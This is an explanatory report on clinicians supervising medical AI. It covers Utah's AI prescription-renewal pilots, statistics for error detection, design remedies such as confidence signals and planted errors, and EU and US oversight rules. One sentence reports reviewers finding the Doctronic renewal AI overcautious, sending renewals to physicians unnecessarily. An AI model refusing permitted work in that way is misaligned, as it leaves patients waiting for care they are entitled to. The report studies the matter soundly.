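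*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about three months into the pilot, mentions no reports of serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

How safe the AI needs to be depends partly on how carefully clinics already handle renewals. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) took this approach when considering whether the AI should have to see the patient's full health record, comparing the information available to the AI with what prescribers across the United States ordinarily have. The relevant comparison is a busy doctor approving a queue of refills at the end of the day, even though that may be a low standard.

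In August, seven months after the launch, the programme was still in its first phase, with physicians reviewing the AI's decisions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list. Doctronic's AI had prepared renewals for months, but there was no report that it had begun issuing them without a physician's approval.

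### What would 250 clean reviews show?

Suppose that reviewers check 250 renewals and find no errors. This is hypothetical, since Utah's reviewers did question some. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a run of 250 good cases can happen by luck. The usual upper limit is the error rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening. If p is the error rate and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, the limit is the value of p for which

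(1 − p × d)ⁿ = 0.05,

where n is the number of reviews. A good approximation is p = 3 ÷ (n × d).

With 250 reviews and perfect reviewers, the limit is 1.2%. If the reviewers catch half of the errors, it is 2.4%. The last column assumes they catch a quarter, close to the 22% of dangerous drugs that Lyell's students caught when their software gave faulty alerts.

| Reviews with no error found | Reviewers catch every error | They catch half | They catch a quarter |
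|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 12% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% | 1.0% |

An error rate of 2.4% would mean 240 wrong renewals in every 10,000. Many would be harmless, such as an extra month of a drug the patient could have stopped. But 250 reviews can't rule out a rare and dangerous mistake. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one renewal in 10,000 causes serious harm, perfect reviewers would need to check about 30,000 renewals without finding a seriously harmful one, and reviewers who caught half of the errors would need to check about 60,000.

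The calculation also assumes that the AI and its patients stay the same. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more medicines, since reviewers had found it overcautious. That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily. But the added approvals would be for renewals of the kind the AI used to send to a physician, so earlier reviews of its approvals would be poor evidence about them. TechTarget describes a related warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford about "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a system after a buyer has accepted it, and the changes get less scrutiny than the original system did.

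Utah has since extended the approach. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three agreements the state announced in October. August AI will renew prescriptions, with review before each refill at first and only after the refill in later phases. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will review the plans in the initial phase. Nolla Health's AI goes further than Doctronic's because it writes first prescriptions for eight topical acne treatments.

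HealthDay reports that a physician will review the prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, the reviews will be weekly and take place after the prescriptions go out. After that, a physician will check at least 10% once a month. This time the company met the licensing board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

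Human supervision is thinnest in the last stage. If Nolla's AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 12 were wrong, a 10% sample would contain about one of the errors, and a reviewer who caught half of those sampled would find one roughly every two months. The audit could reveal a large rise in errors but would correct very few individual prescriptions. Such an audit may be a sensible use of a physician's time for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It would be much harder to defend for the blood thinners that worried Smith, because a patient could bleed long before the monthly check.

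## Which designs, training and workflows reduce these errors?

An audit like Nolla's finds most wrong prescriptions after patients have used them, if it finds them at all. To prevent harm, clinicians have to catch errors before the AI's output takes effect. Researchers have tested several ways to help them do this, including changes to the screen and to training. They have run fewer trials of changes to how a hospital organises the work.

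### Making clinicians think first

Doctors used cognitive forcing long before AI, in checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 lay people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, removed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained its suggestions.

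The experiment had three forcing designs. In one, the suggestion appeared only when the participant clicked a button. In another, participants answered first and could then revise. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. Other groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, or had no AI.

People followed fewer wrong suggestions with the forcing designs than when they saw the advice immediately, although they still followed some that made their answers worse. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people more if they had a high "need for cognition" (a liking for effortful thinking). In a hospital, the designs might therefore be least useful for staff who are disinclined to check the AI's advice.

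Results in clinical tasks have been worse. Making an initial judgement did not help participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study when the heart-sound AI failed, and physicians in Everett's study did no better when they answered before seeing the AI's diagnoses. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric judgements of violence risk, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from an AI's recommendations.

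An experiment outside medicine suggests why letting people request advice may not help. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people followed both correct and incorrect advice more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed its correct answers. Overall performance did not change significantly.

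A milder approach is to give clinicians several options, so they have to choose. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with 228 American critical care physicians. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating it means deciding how much fluid and how much blood-pressure-raising medication to give. Each physician saw up to six difficult cases, one of them without AI. Five sepsis experts had already scored every possible treatment.

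| What physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best when the AI gave a single recommendation, and significantly better than when it gave options to avoid. No type of advice significantly improved their performance compared with no AI, although the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077).

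The physicians who saw one recommendation were right far more often than the AI was. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighboring option on the treatment grid, such as the same drug dose with a different amount of fluid. Five of them wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Physicians who saw several options sometimes complained that the options conflicted. Five comments are weak evidence for an explanation, but the experiment shows that a less prescriptive design can fail to make doctors think more carefully.

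Forcing clinicians to reflect also takes time. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a prototype for ophthalmologists that let them hear the patient's story first, asked them to justify their decision, and prompted them to consider the opposite. It addressed a real problem, because their existing AI screened only for diabetic eye disease, not glaucoma or tumours. But if such prompts add one minute per patient, a doctor who screens 60 patients needs another hour.

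### Warning clinicians about doubtful advice

Another remedy is to direct clinicians' attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues found that planted errors lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points. They then tested a warning signal in a second randomised trial, which they posted as a preprint in June 2026.

Seventy-two physicians who had trained in using AI assessed six written cases and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each one. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

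According to Qazi and colleagues' registry entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated its confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models gave 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, an average rating of 80% would turn the light red and an average of 95% would turn it orange.

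Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). If all of that gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases were about 15 points higher. This is the most direct evidence so far that a design can reduce the harm from a language model's wrong advice. But the true gain could be close to one point, and the study doesn't separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure.

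Such a signal would also be less likely to work in a clinic, where far fewer than half of the recommendations should be wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of sound ones. When half are wrong, nine out of ten red lights are justified. When 2% are wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 18 justified red lights and 98 false ones, so fewer than one in six is justified. Physicians might then learn to ignore red lights as they ignore drug alerts.

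### What if the rating models make the same mistake?

GPT-5.1 gave the advice and was also one of the three models that rated it. But the researchers had planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was not rating its own mistakes. In ordinary use, a model might be more likely to approve a mistake that came from its own reasoning. The other two models could also make the same mistake, especially if they were trained on similar text.

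Suppose each of three models misses 20% of wrong recommendations. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same wrong recommendation only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But suppose all three miss the same 15% of wrong recommendations and miss the rest independently. Each model still misses 20% overall, but all three miss the same one about 15% of the time, nearly 19 times as often. The traffic light could be green for these errors, and the physician would have less reason to check them than if there were no light.

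Medical AI models share some mistakes. In *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026) tested two models that estimate how much of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber leaves with each beat. One learned from about 7,500 ultrasound videos at Stanford, the other from about a million at Yale. On 4,010 videos from a Boston hospital, both overestimated low values, which would make failing hearts look healthier. Both also struggled with poor-quality views and with scans that used a contrast agent. If a hospital had used one model to check the other, their agreement would have been most misleading for some of the patients with the weakest hearts.

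To test a warning signal properly, researchers would need to use the advising model's real mistakes and report how often the signal was green for them.

### Letting the AI withhold an answer

With selective prediction, the AI answers only when its estimated risk of error is low enough and leaves the other cases to clinicians. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors among the answers it gives, but more work for clinicians.

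*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes an AI that classified endoscopy images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. In one test, the images had a different resolution from the training images.

| | All images | The 25% the AI was surest about |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 68.3% | 85.2% |
| Abnormal images detected | 46.1% | 61.1% |
| Normal images recognised | 84.5% | 98.5% |

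The improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that about 36 of every 100 images the AI kept were abnormal, and that it missed about 14 of those and gave about one false alarm. A clinic that relied on the AI for these images would miss many abnormalities, and clinicians would still have to read the other 75% of images. On images more like its training data, the AI was right about all of the 25% it was most confident about. It was therefore less safe on unfamiliar images, where a hospital would most want to know when the AI might be wrong.

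Withholding uncertain results may also remove the cases in which clinicians most want help. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma Fail* tested models that outline liver tumours on scans. When one model withheld its results for the 30% of scans it was least certain about, the complete failure rate fell from 28.8% across all scans to 7.2% among the rest. Most of the tumours in the withheld scans were small, and in 22 of those 35 scans the model had outlined nothing. Sending those 22 to a radiologist would prevent some omission errors, because clinicians could mistake a blank result for an all-clear. But in a clinic where most patients have no tumour, most blank results would be correct, and a radiologist would have to review them all.

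The total number of missed diagnoses also depends on the clinician who reads the cases the AI doesn't handle. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The AI handles 600 patients, including 20 with the disease, and misses five of them. A clinician reads the other 400 and misses 10% of the 80 patients with the disease. Together they miss 13, compared with ten if she had read all 1,000 at the same miss rate. Disease is twice as common among the cases she now reads, which should make her less likely to miss it, but she would have to miss no more than five of the 80 to match her result on all 1,000.

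Few studies have examined how people respond to a withheld case. In 2022 Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues reported that, in an experiment with wildlife conservation images, people did better when they were told that the system had withheld a case but were not shown its guess. It is unclear whether busy clinicians would respond the same way, or would spend less time on the cases the AI had already answered.

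### Explanations that make checking easier

In Jabbour's trial, explanations in the form of highlighted X-rays did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model, though designers have long hoped that explanations would let people see when an AI's reasoning is wrong.

In five experiments with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. An explanation such as "dose based on a weight of 25 kg" could have helped the doctor who saw the toddler in Bokser's case, because she could have compared the number with the child in front of her. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows where the AI found its evidence, but the radiologist still has to interpret that part of the image.

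Explanations have helped in some radiology tasks. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy patients, was 83.8% when the AI's output came with explanations and 79.1% when it didn't. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the improvement came from healthy X-rays, where explanations raised accuracy from about 68% to 77%. This could spare patients unnecessary tests, but it did not reduce missed disease.

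Some explanations may make a wrong answer more convincing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, with AI ratings, and with AI ratings plus heatmaps. The researchers had shifted 30% of the ratings by one category, so the errors looked plausible. The test included only two radiologists at each level of experience, too few to show much about who is most vulnerable, but its design is a good one for hospitals to copy. Vendors that want to show their explanations are safe should test them on wrong answers as well as right ones.

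### Training with failures

General courses teach clinicians that AI makes mistakes, but there is little evidence that this knowledge helps them catch those mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered physicians' scores even though they had taken a 20-hour AI course.

Training can let people experience an aid's failures instead of only warning them that it might fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people running a simulated process plant. A computer aid diagnosed faults, and participants could verify each diagnosis by looking up readings. During training, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses, while the rest only heard that it might fail. Those who had experienced failures later checked more of the relevant readings, though not all of them. Some participants followed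 a wrong diagnosis at the end, so the training reduced complacency more clearly than commission errors.

People learn little from AI failures they don't recognise. Feedback seemed to help programmers in Dissanayake's study find hidden defects, but physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study still believed meaningless labels after seeing every outcome. A good exercise would therefore show clinicians the AI's mistake straight after they decide, along with the evidence that could have exposed it. For a tool that merges medicine lists, clinicians might practise on cases in which a stopped drug is mentioned on the last page of a hospital letter.

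Training clinicians on an AI tool's failures takes staff time, and someone has to collect new examples whenever the tool changes. If clinicians practise mostly on mistakes, they may start rejecting sound advice, so the exercises need to include correct output too. No trial seems to have compared this training with a general AI course for clinicians who supervise AI.

### Planting known errors in the work

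Hospitals could also plant errors in everyday work to measure how many their staff catch. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-rays of real bags. When the screener responds, the software tells her the threat was artificial. Managers learn how well she performs on an ordinary shift, when she does not know which bag is a test.

In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe tried something similar with mammograms. They added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. A hospital that tested its staff only in special sessions could therefore overestimate how well they perform at work.

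A hospital can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones its reviewers miss. Suppose it plants 40 and the reviewers catch 24, or 60%. If they also find 30 real errors in that period, there were probably about 50 in total (30 ÷ 0.6), of which they missed about 20. The estimate is rough, because with only 40 planted errors the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 74%. It also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

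Planting errors in the AI's output makes errors less rare, which should raise detection but also increase false alarms. In the earlier signal-detection example, 1% of outputs are wrong and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If the hospital plants errors in another 1% of outputs, the ideal reviewer will catch 84% of errors instead of 74.5%. In 10,000 outputs, she will catch ten more real errors but flag about 700 more correct outputs. At that ratio, the added false alarms outweigh the benefit. A reviewer who underestimates the error rate has more to gain, because planted errors could correct her estimate.

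Clinical software must keep planted errors from reaching patients. In a radiology archive, it could remove the false case as soon as the radiologist responds. Planting a wrong drug order in a real patient's chart is riskier, so invented patients would be safer, provided they look real enough. Staff may also see secret tests as a trap, especially if managers use the results to discipline individuals.

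### Giving reviewers time and different evidence

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that effective oversight requires someone with an assigned role, suitable training, enough time and the power to intervene. Otherwise, an organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They propose a framework but do not measure whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

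The simplest way to protect reviewers' time is to limit how many outputs each person reviews. US regulations allow laboratory staff who screen cervical smears by eye to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. If checking an AI's draft properly takes three minutes, a doctor with two hours can review 40. A hospital that produces 120 drafts would then need three doctors, or it would have to decide openly which drafts to leave unchecked.

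No trial seems to have tested such a limit for AI review. The evidence on fatigue from breast screening is also not very clear. In 2016, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported on an English trial involving more than a million women. In half of the batches, the second reader saw the mammograms in a different order from the first, so that their attention would not dip on the same cases. This did not increase the number of cancers detected. Trained readers may tire less within a batch than laboratory volunteers do. A limit should probably depend on how long a good check takes, not just on the hours worked.

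More time doesn't help if the reviewer has only the information the AI had. In the toddler's case, a pharmacist who recalculated the dose from the recorded 25 kg would have got the same wrong answer, but a nurse who weighed the child again would have found the mistake. A hospital can identify the information most likely to mislead the AI and give the reviewer another source for it. That source might be a recording of the visit for a drafted note, or the patient's own tablets for a merged medicine list. Independent evidence takes effort to collect, so it makes most sense where an error could do serious harm.

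The same reasoning supports asking for approval only before orders or messages that could seriously harm someone. The doctor with 300 approval requests a day had 20 seconds for each. If only 30 of them carry that risk, she can spend 200 seconds on each. The approval screen also has to show the evidence from earlier steps, because that is where the agent made its mistake with the heart patient's medicines.

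Drug alerts provide some evidence that selective alerting helps. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues reported in 2009 that prescribers accepted 29% of drug-interaction alerts at a hospital that ranked them by severity, and 10% at a hospital that did not. The hospitals may have differed in other ways.

A randomised trial by Brian Strom and colleagues, published in 2010, tested a stronger barrier, an alert that made it almost impossible to order the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Septra). After the alert, prescribers left out the second drug 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A barrier this strong needs a quick way to make exceptions, with someone available to answer at night.

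These checks on individual patients won't reliably reveal a gradual decline in the AI's performance. Detecting one quickly requires verified cases from many doctors. In an example about brain scans, Gaube and colleagues have a radiologist correct one patient's report while a clinical safety officer watches for drift across many patients. Central monitoring costs money for data and analysts, and it can't correct a wrong report in time to help a patient who has already received it.

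### Testing a device before release

Human factors engineers try to find many of these problems before a medical device reaches a hospital. The main international standard for this work, IEC 62366-1, describes a process called usability engineering. Engineers first specify who will use the device, where and for what. They then study what mistakes users might make, change the design, and test it with users.

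In a task analysis, designers divide the work into steps and identify what the user must notice, understand and do at each one. To approve the heart patient's medicines, for example, the doctor must notice that the hospital started a new drug, understand that it replaces ramipril, and remove ramipril from the orders. A designer who describes the task only as "click approve" will leave out the noticing and understanding, which matter most.

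In a use-related risk analysis, the team lists the errors a user could make at each step, the harm each error could cause and what might prevent it. An analysis of the clinic's agent might include these entries.

| Task | Possible use error | Possible harm | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the merged list | The doctor reads the list but not the hospital letter | The patient takes two drugs that are dangerous together | Display the source for continuing each old drug, and mark any without one |
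| Tell whether orders are waiting | The doctor thinks they need her approval, but they go out after two hours | A wrong order reaches the pharmacy | Display the time left, and hold high-risk drugs until she responds |
| Cancel a wrong order | The doctor cancels the order but not the message | The patient still takes the old tablets she has at home | Stop both together, and prompt a call if the message has gone |

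Engineers prioritize errors that could cause serious harm, even those that seem unlikely. They prefer to remove the hazard through design, because warnings and training depend on the user remembering them.

The team then runs simulated-use tests with representative users. For the clinic's agent, these should be doctors who handle refills, working in a realistic setting with normal interruptions and only the training they would receive at work. Observers record mistakes and near misses without helping, then ask each doctor what she saw and why she acted as she did. Teams run small tests during development and a final one on the finished design. Some of the AI's outputs have to be wrong so that the test shows whether doctors catch errors.

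The FDA's guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users for the final usability test. If an ordering screen would confuse 10% of users, the chance that it confuses at least one of 15 is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. If it would confuse 1%, the chance is only 14%. Usability tests are therefore good at finding common design faults, and they cost far less than a national recall, but they can't measure rare errors or show that doctors will stay watchful for months.

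### How strong is the evidence for each remedy?

The table lists the remedies roughly in order of how well researchers have tested them, starting with the strongest evidence. The order doesn't reflect how much a hospital needs each one.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Result | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking dangerous orders | Randomised trial in hospital care | Large change in prescribing | Delays to necessary treatment |
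| Confidence signals | Randomised trial with physicians, on written cases | 7.6-point gain | False warnings, and false reassurance when models share an error |
| Explanations | Several randomised experiments, some with clinicians | Mixed; better when they make checking easier | Can make wrong advice convincing |
| Cognitive forcing | Several randomised experiments | Helped lay people; little or no benefit in clinical tasks | Time, and users dislike it |
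| Failure training | Small laboratory experiment | More checking, but still incomplete | Staff time, and possible distrust of sound advice |
| Planted errors | Use in airports and a study in breast screening | Measures detection; improvement in AI review untested | Extra work, and a danger if an error escapes |
| Usability testing | Established engineering practice | Finds common design faults | Misses rare errors and gradual changes in behaviour |
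| Selective prediction | Tests on stored images, without clinicians | Fewer errors in the cases the AI keeps | Missed disease in those cases, and harder work for clinicians |
| Central monitoring | Statistical reasoning and a few live studies | Can detect declines that one clinician would miss | Needs verified outcomes |
| Independent data for the reviewer | Reasoning and incident reports | Can expose errors in the AI's input | Time to collect the data |
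| Approval only for high-harm actions | Indirect evidence from drug alerts | More time for each important check | Errors in steps nobody reviews |
| Limits on review volume | Precedent in cervical screening | Untested for AI review | More staff, or more unchecked output |
| General AI courses | No comparison with untrained clinicians | Trained physicians still followed wrong advice | False confidence that training has solved the problem |

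## What do law and regulation expect of the supervising clinician?

An individual clinician can't carry out most of these remedies, such as redesigning the approval screen, planting test errors or hiring a second reviewer, but regulators still expect her to catch the AI's mistakes. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before it takes effect (Toro-Tobon, 2026, *Clinician in the loop*). The rules differ in what developers and hospitals must give her for that review.

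### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Unusually for a law, the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively while the systems are in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These systems include the AI in most medical devices that need an outside body's approval before sale.

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, usually a hospital or clinic. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

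- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If those logs record how often clinicians reverse the output, hospitals will have some of the evidence they now lack about how clinicians check it. Neither article guarantees the clinician enough time, although a court could read "necessary support" to include it.

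Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since planted errors misled even the trained physicians in Qazi's first trial. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also objects that the law focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Developers can't reduce a doctor's workload, for example, even if their manuals warn about over-reliance.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find it odd that the list names this one bias and leaves out exhaustion and motivation. They also point out that it covers the system's output but not its input. In the toddler's case, the error was in the input, a weight of 25 kg. Article 26 requires hospitals to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative, but this requirement seems aimed at the kind of data rather than at a mistyped number.

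Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border work. The article does not require a second person to verify a cancer diagnosis.

Regulators have not settled how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that a hospital has a stop button, a manual and a training record. To find out whether its doctors catch errors, the inspector would need a test with planted errors, similar to those used in airports.

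### When the European rule will apply

The original Act would have applied these rules to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* shows. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for products including medical devices. Software for emergency patient triage is on a separate list in the Act, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for that list.

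Many systems will be exempt from Article 14 even then. Under the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a system already on the market is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An X-ray reader that a company launches in July 2028 and sells to private clinics could therefore stay exempt as long as it gets only minor updates. This may discourage developers from making major design changes, including ones that would help clinicians find errors.

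The rules for devices may also change before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making medical device law the main framework for AI devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants medical institutions to have rules on the human oversight of high-risk devices. Its position is not yet law.

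### The American test

In the United States, the clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations.
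4. It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on it.

Software that reads medical images or ECGs does not meet the first condition. A drug-interaction alert that names both drugs and cites its evidence would probably meet all four. For software that gives advice based on a patient's record, the fourth condition is often the hardest to meet.

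Software can meet that condition if it lets clinicians review its reasoning and its developer intends them to. It can therefore escape regulation even if clinicians rarely review the reasoning or learn little from it. Most of Lyell's students, for example, opened the drug reference when their alerts were faulty and still missed the dangerous drug.

In its September 2022 guidance on decision support, the FDA considered automation bias more likely when software gives a single answer than when it gives several options. It judged the bias to be worse in urgent situations, because the clinician has no time to look at other information. The agency therefore treated software, such as a sepsis alarm, as a device if it gave a specific diagnosis or supported a time-critical decision.

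The FDA's January 2026 revision is more lenient about software that recommends a single option. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against it. Software for time-critical decisions is still not exempt, because a clinician who must act at once cannot review the basis for its advice.

Sivaraman's experiment gives the change some support, because critical care physicians did at least as well with one recommended treatment as with several options. But the developer now has to judge that only one option is appropriate. If the developer is wrong, the clinician won't see the alternative that might have made her reconsider.

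The FDA also considers time pressure only when it comes from the patient's condition, not from the doctor's workload. A doctor with 20 seconds for each routine refill has no more chance to review the basis for a recommendation than one treating a stroke, but her software could still qualify for the exemption.

Clinicians also use AI that no regulator has examined. According to Toro-Tobon, risk scores in emergency departments are often developed locally, generative AI in primary care is often general-purpose, and both are often unregulated. For those tools, the clinician's review may be the main safeguard.

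### Which conditions does a busy clinician meet?

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight, developed from philosophical accounts of moral responsibility. An overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four well enough for the task.

| Condition | What it requires | A busy clinician's position |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does or what follows from it | Usually met when the AI advises or waits for approval; lost if an order goes out before she looks |
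| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Often missing, because the decisive fact is on another screen or the AI's reasoning is obscure |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out, which requires sustained attention | Weakens with long watches, tiredness and interruptions |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Usually met, though workload and fear of blame can conflict with it |

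The UCSF nurse had causal power, since she could have chosen not to give the tablets. Nothing in her account suggests bad intentions. But she lacked epistemic access, because she did not know what dose the pharmacist had intended.

The override and stop functions in Article 14 give the overseer causal power, and the duties about understanding and interpretation give her epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues find little in Article 14 corresponding to fitting intentions. They describe a role conflict when the overseer also uses the system to do her job. For example, a doctor may be responsible both for finding the AI's errors and for seeing all the patients in a full waiting room, and careful checking makes it harder to see them all.

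Time pressure can undermine several conditions at once. A doctor who has two hours to veto an agent's orders formally has causal power. But if she spends those two hours treating a bleeding patient, she can neither stop the orders nor know what is in them.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. A clinician is therefore not morally responsible for missing an error she had no means of knowing about. Taken literally, their definition would also excuse a doctor who knew nothing because she never opened the record. It would be fairer to judge her by what she could have found out in the time she had. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their account as a blueprint for legal responsibility, because legal definitions vary between countries and areas of law.

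### What mock jurors blamed

In a US malpractice case, a jury may have to decide whether a doctor met her duty of care. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how an AI affects that judgement. The 282 participants read about a fictional 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

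For some participants, the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. For the others, the radiologist had read it twice, first without the AI's result and then with it.

| Radiologist's procedure | Participants who found a breach of duty |
|---|---|
| One reading, with the AI's result | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| Two readings, the first without the AI | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33, calculated from the counts. The extra reading reduced the blame even though the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, with the same harm to the patient.

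AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine, but this explanation fits poorly because the radiologist in the story given to participants had overruled the machine. Participants may instead have given the radiologist credit for effort. Bernstein and colleagues also expect two readings to reduce automation bias, though they would take more time. However, answering before seeing the AI's output gave clinicians no advantage in Schlicker's and Everett's experiments. A hospital that adopts double reading to protect its radiologists from lawsuits may not be protecting its patients.

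The experiment tested only a case in which the AI was right. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether two readings would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality. A real jury would also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case before deciding.

An earlier experiment by the same team did include cases that the AI missed. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI had found the abnormality, and less when they learned the AI's error rates. In one version, they learned that half of the AI's positive results were false, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* At that rate, a radiologist who rejects a flag with no other evidence is as likely to be right as wrong. Jurors who don't know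 the rate may assume that she ignored a clear warning.

### The incentive to agree

Toro-Tobon gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst on ultrasound, while an AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's result, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

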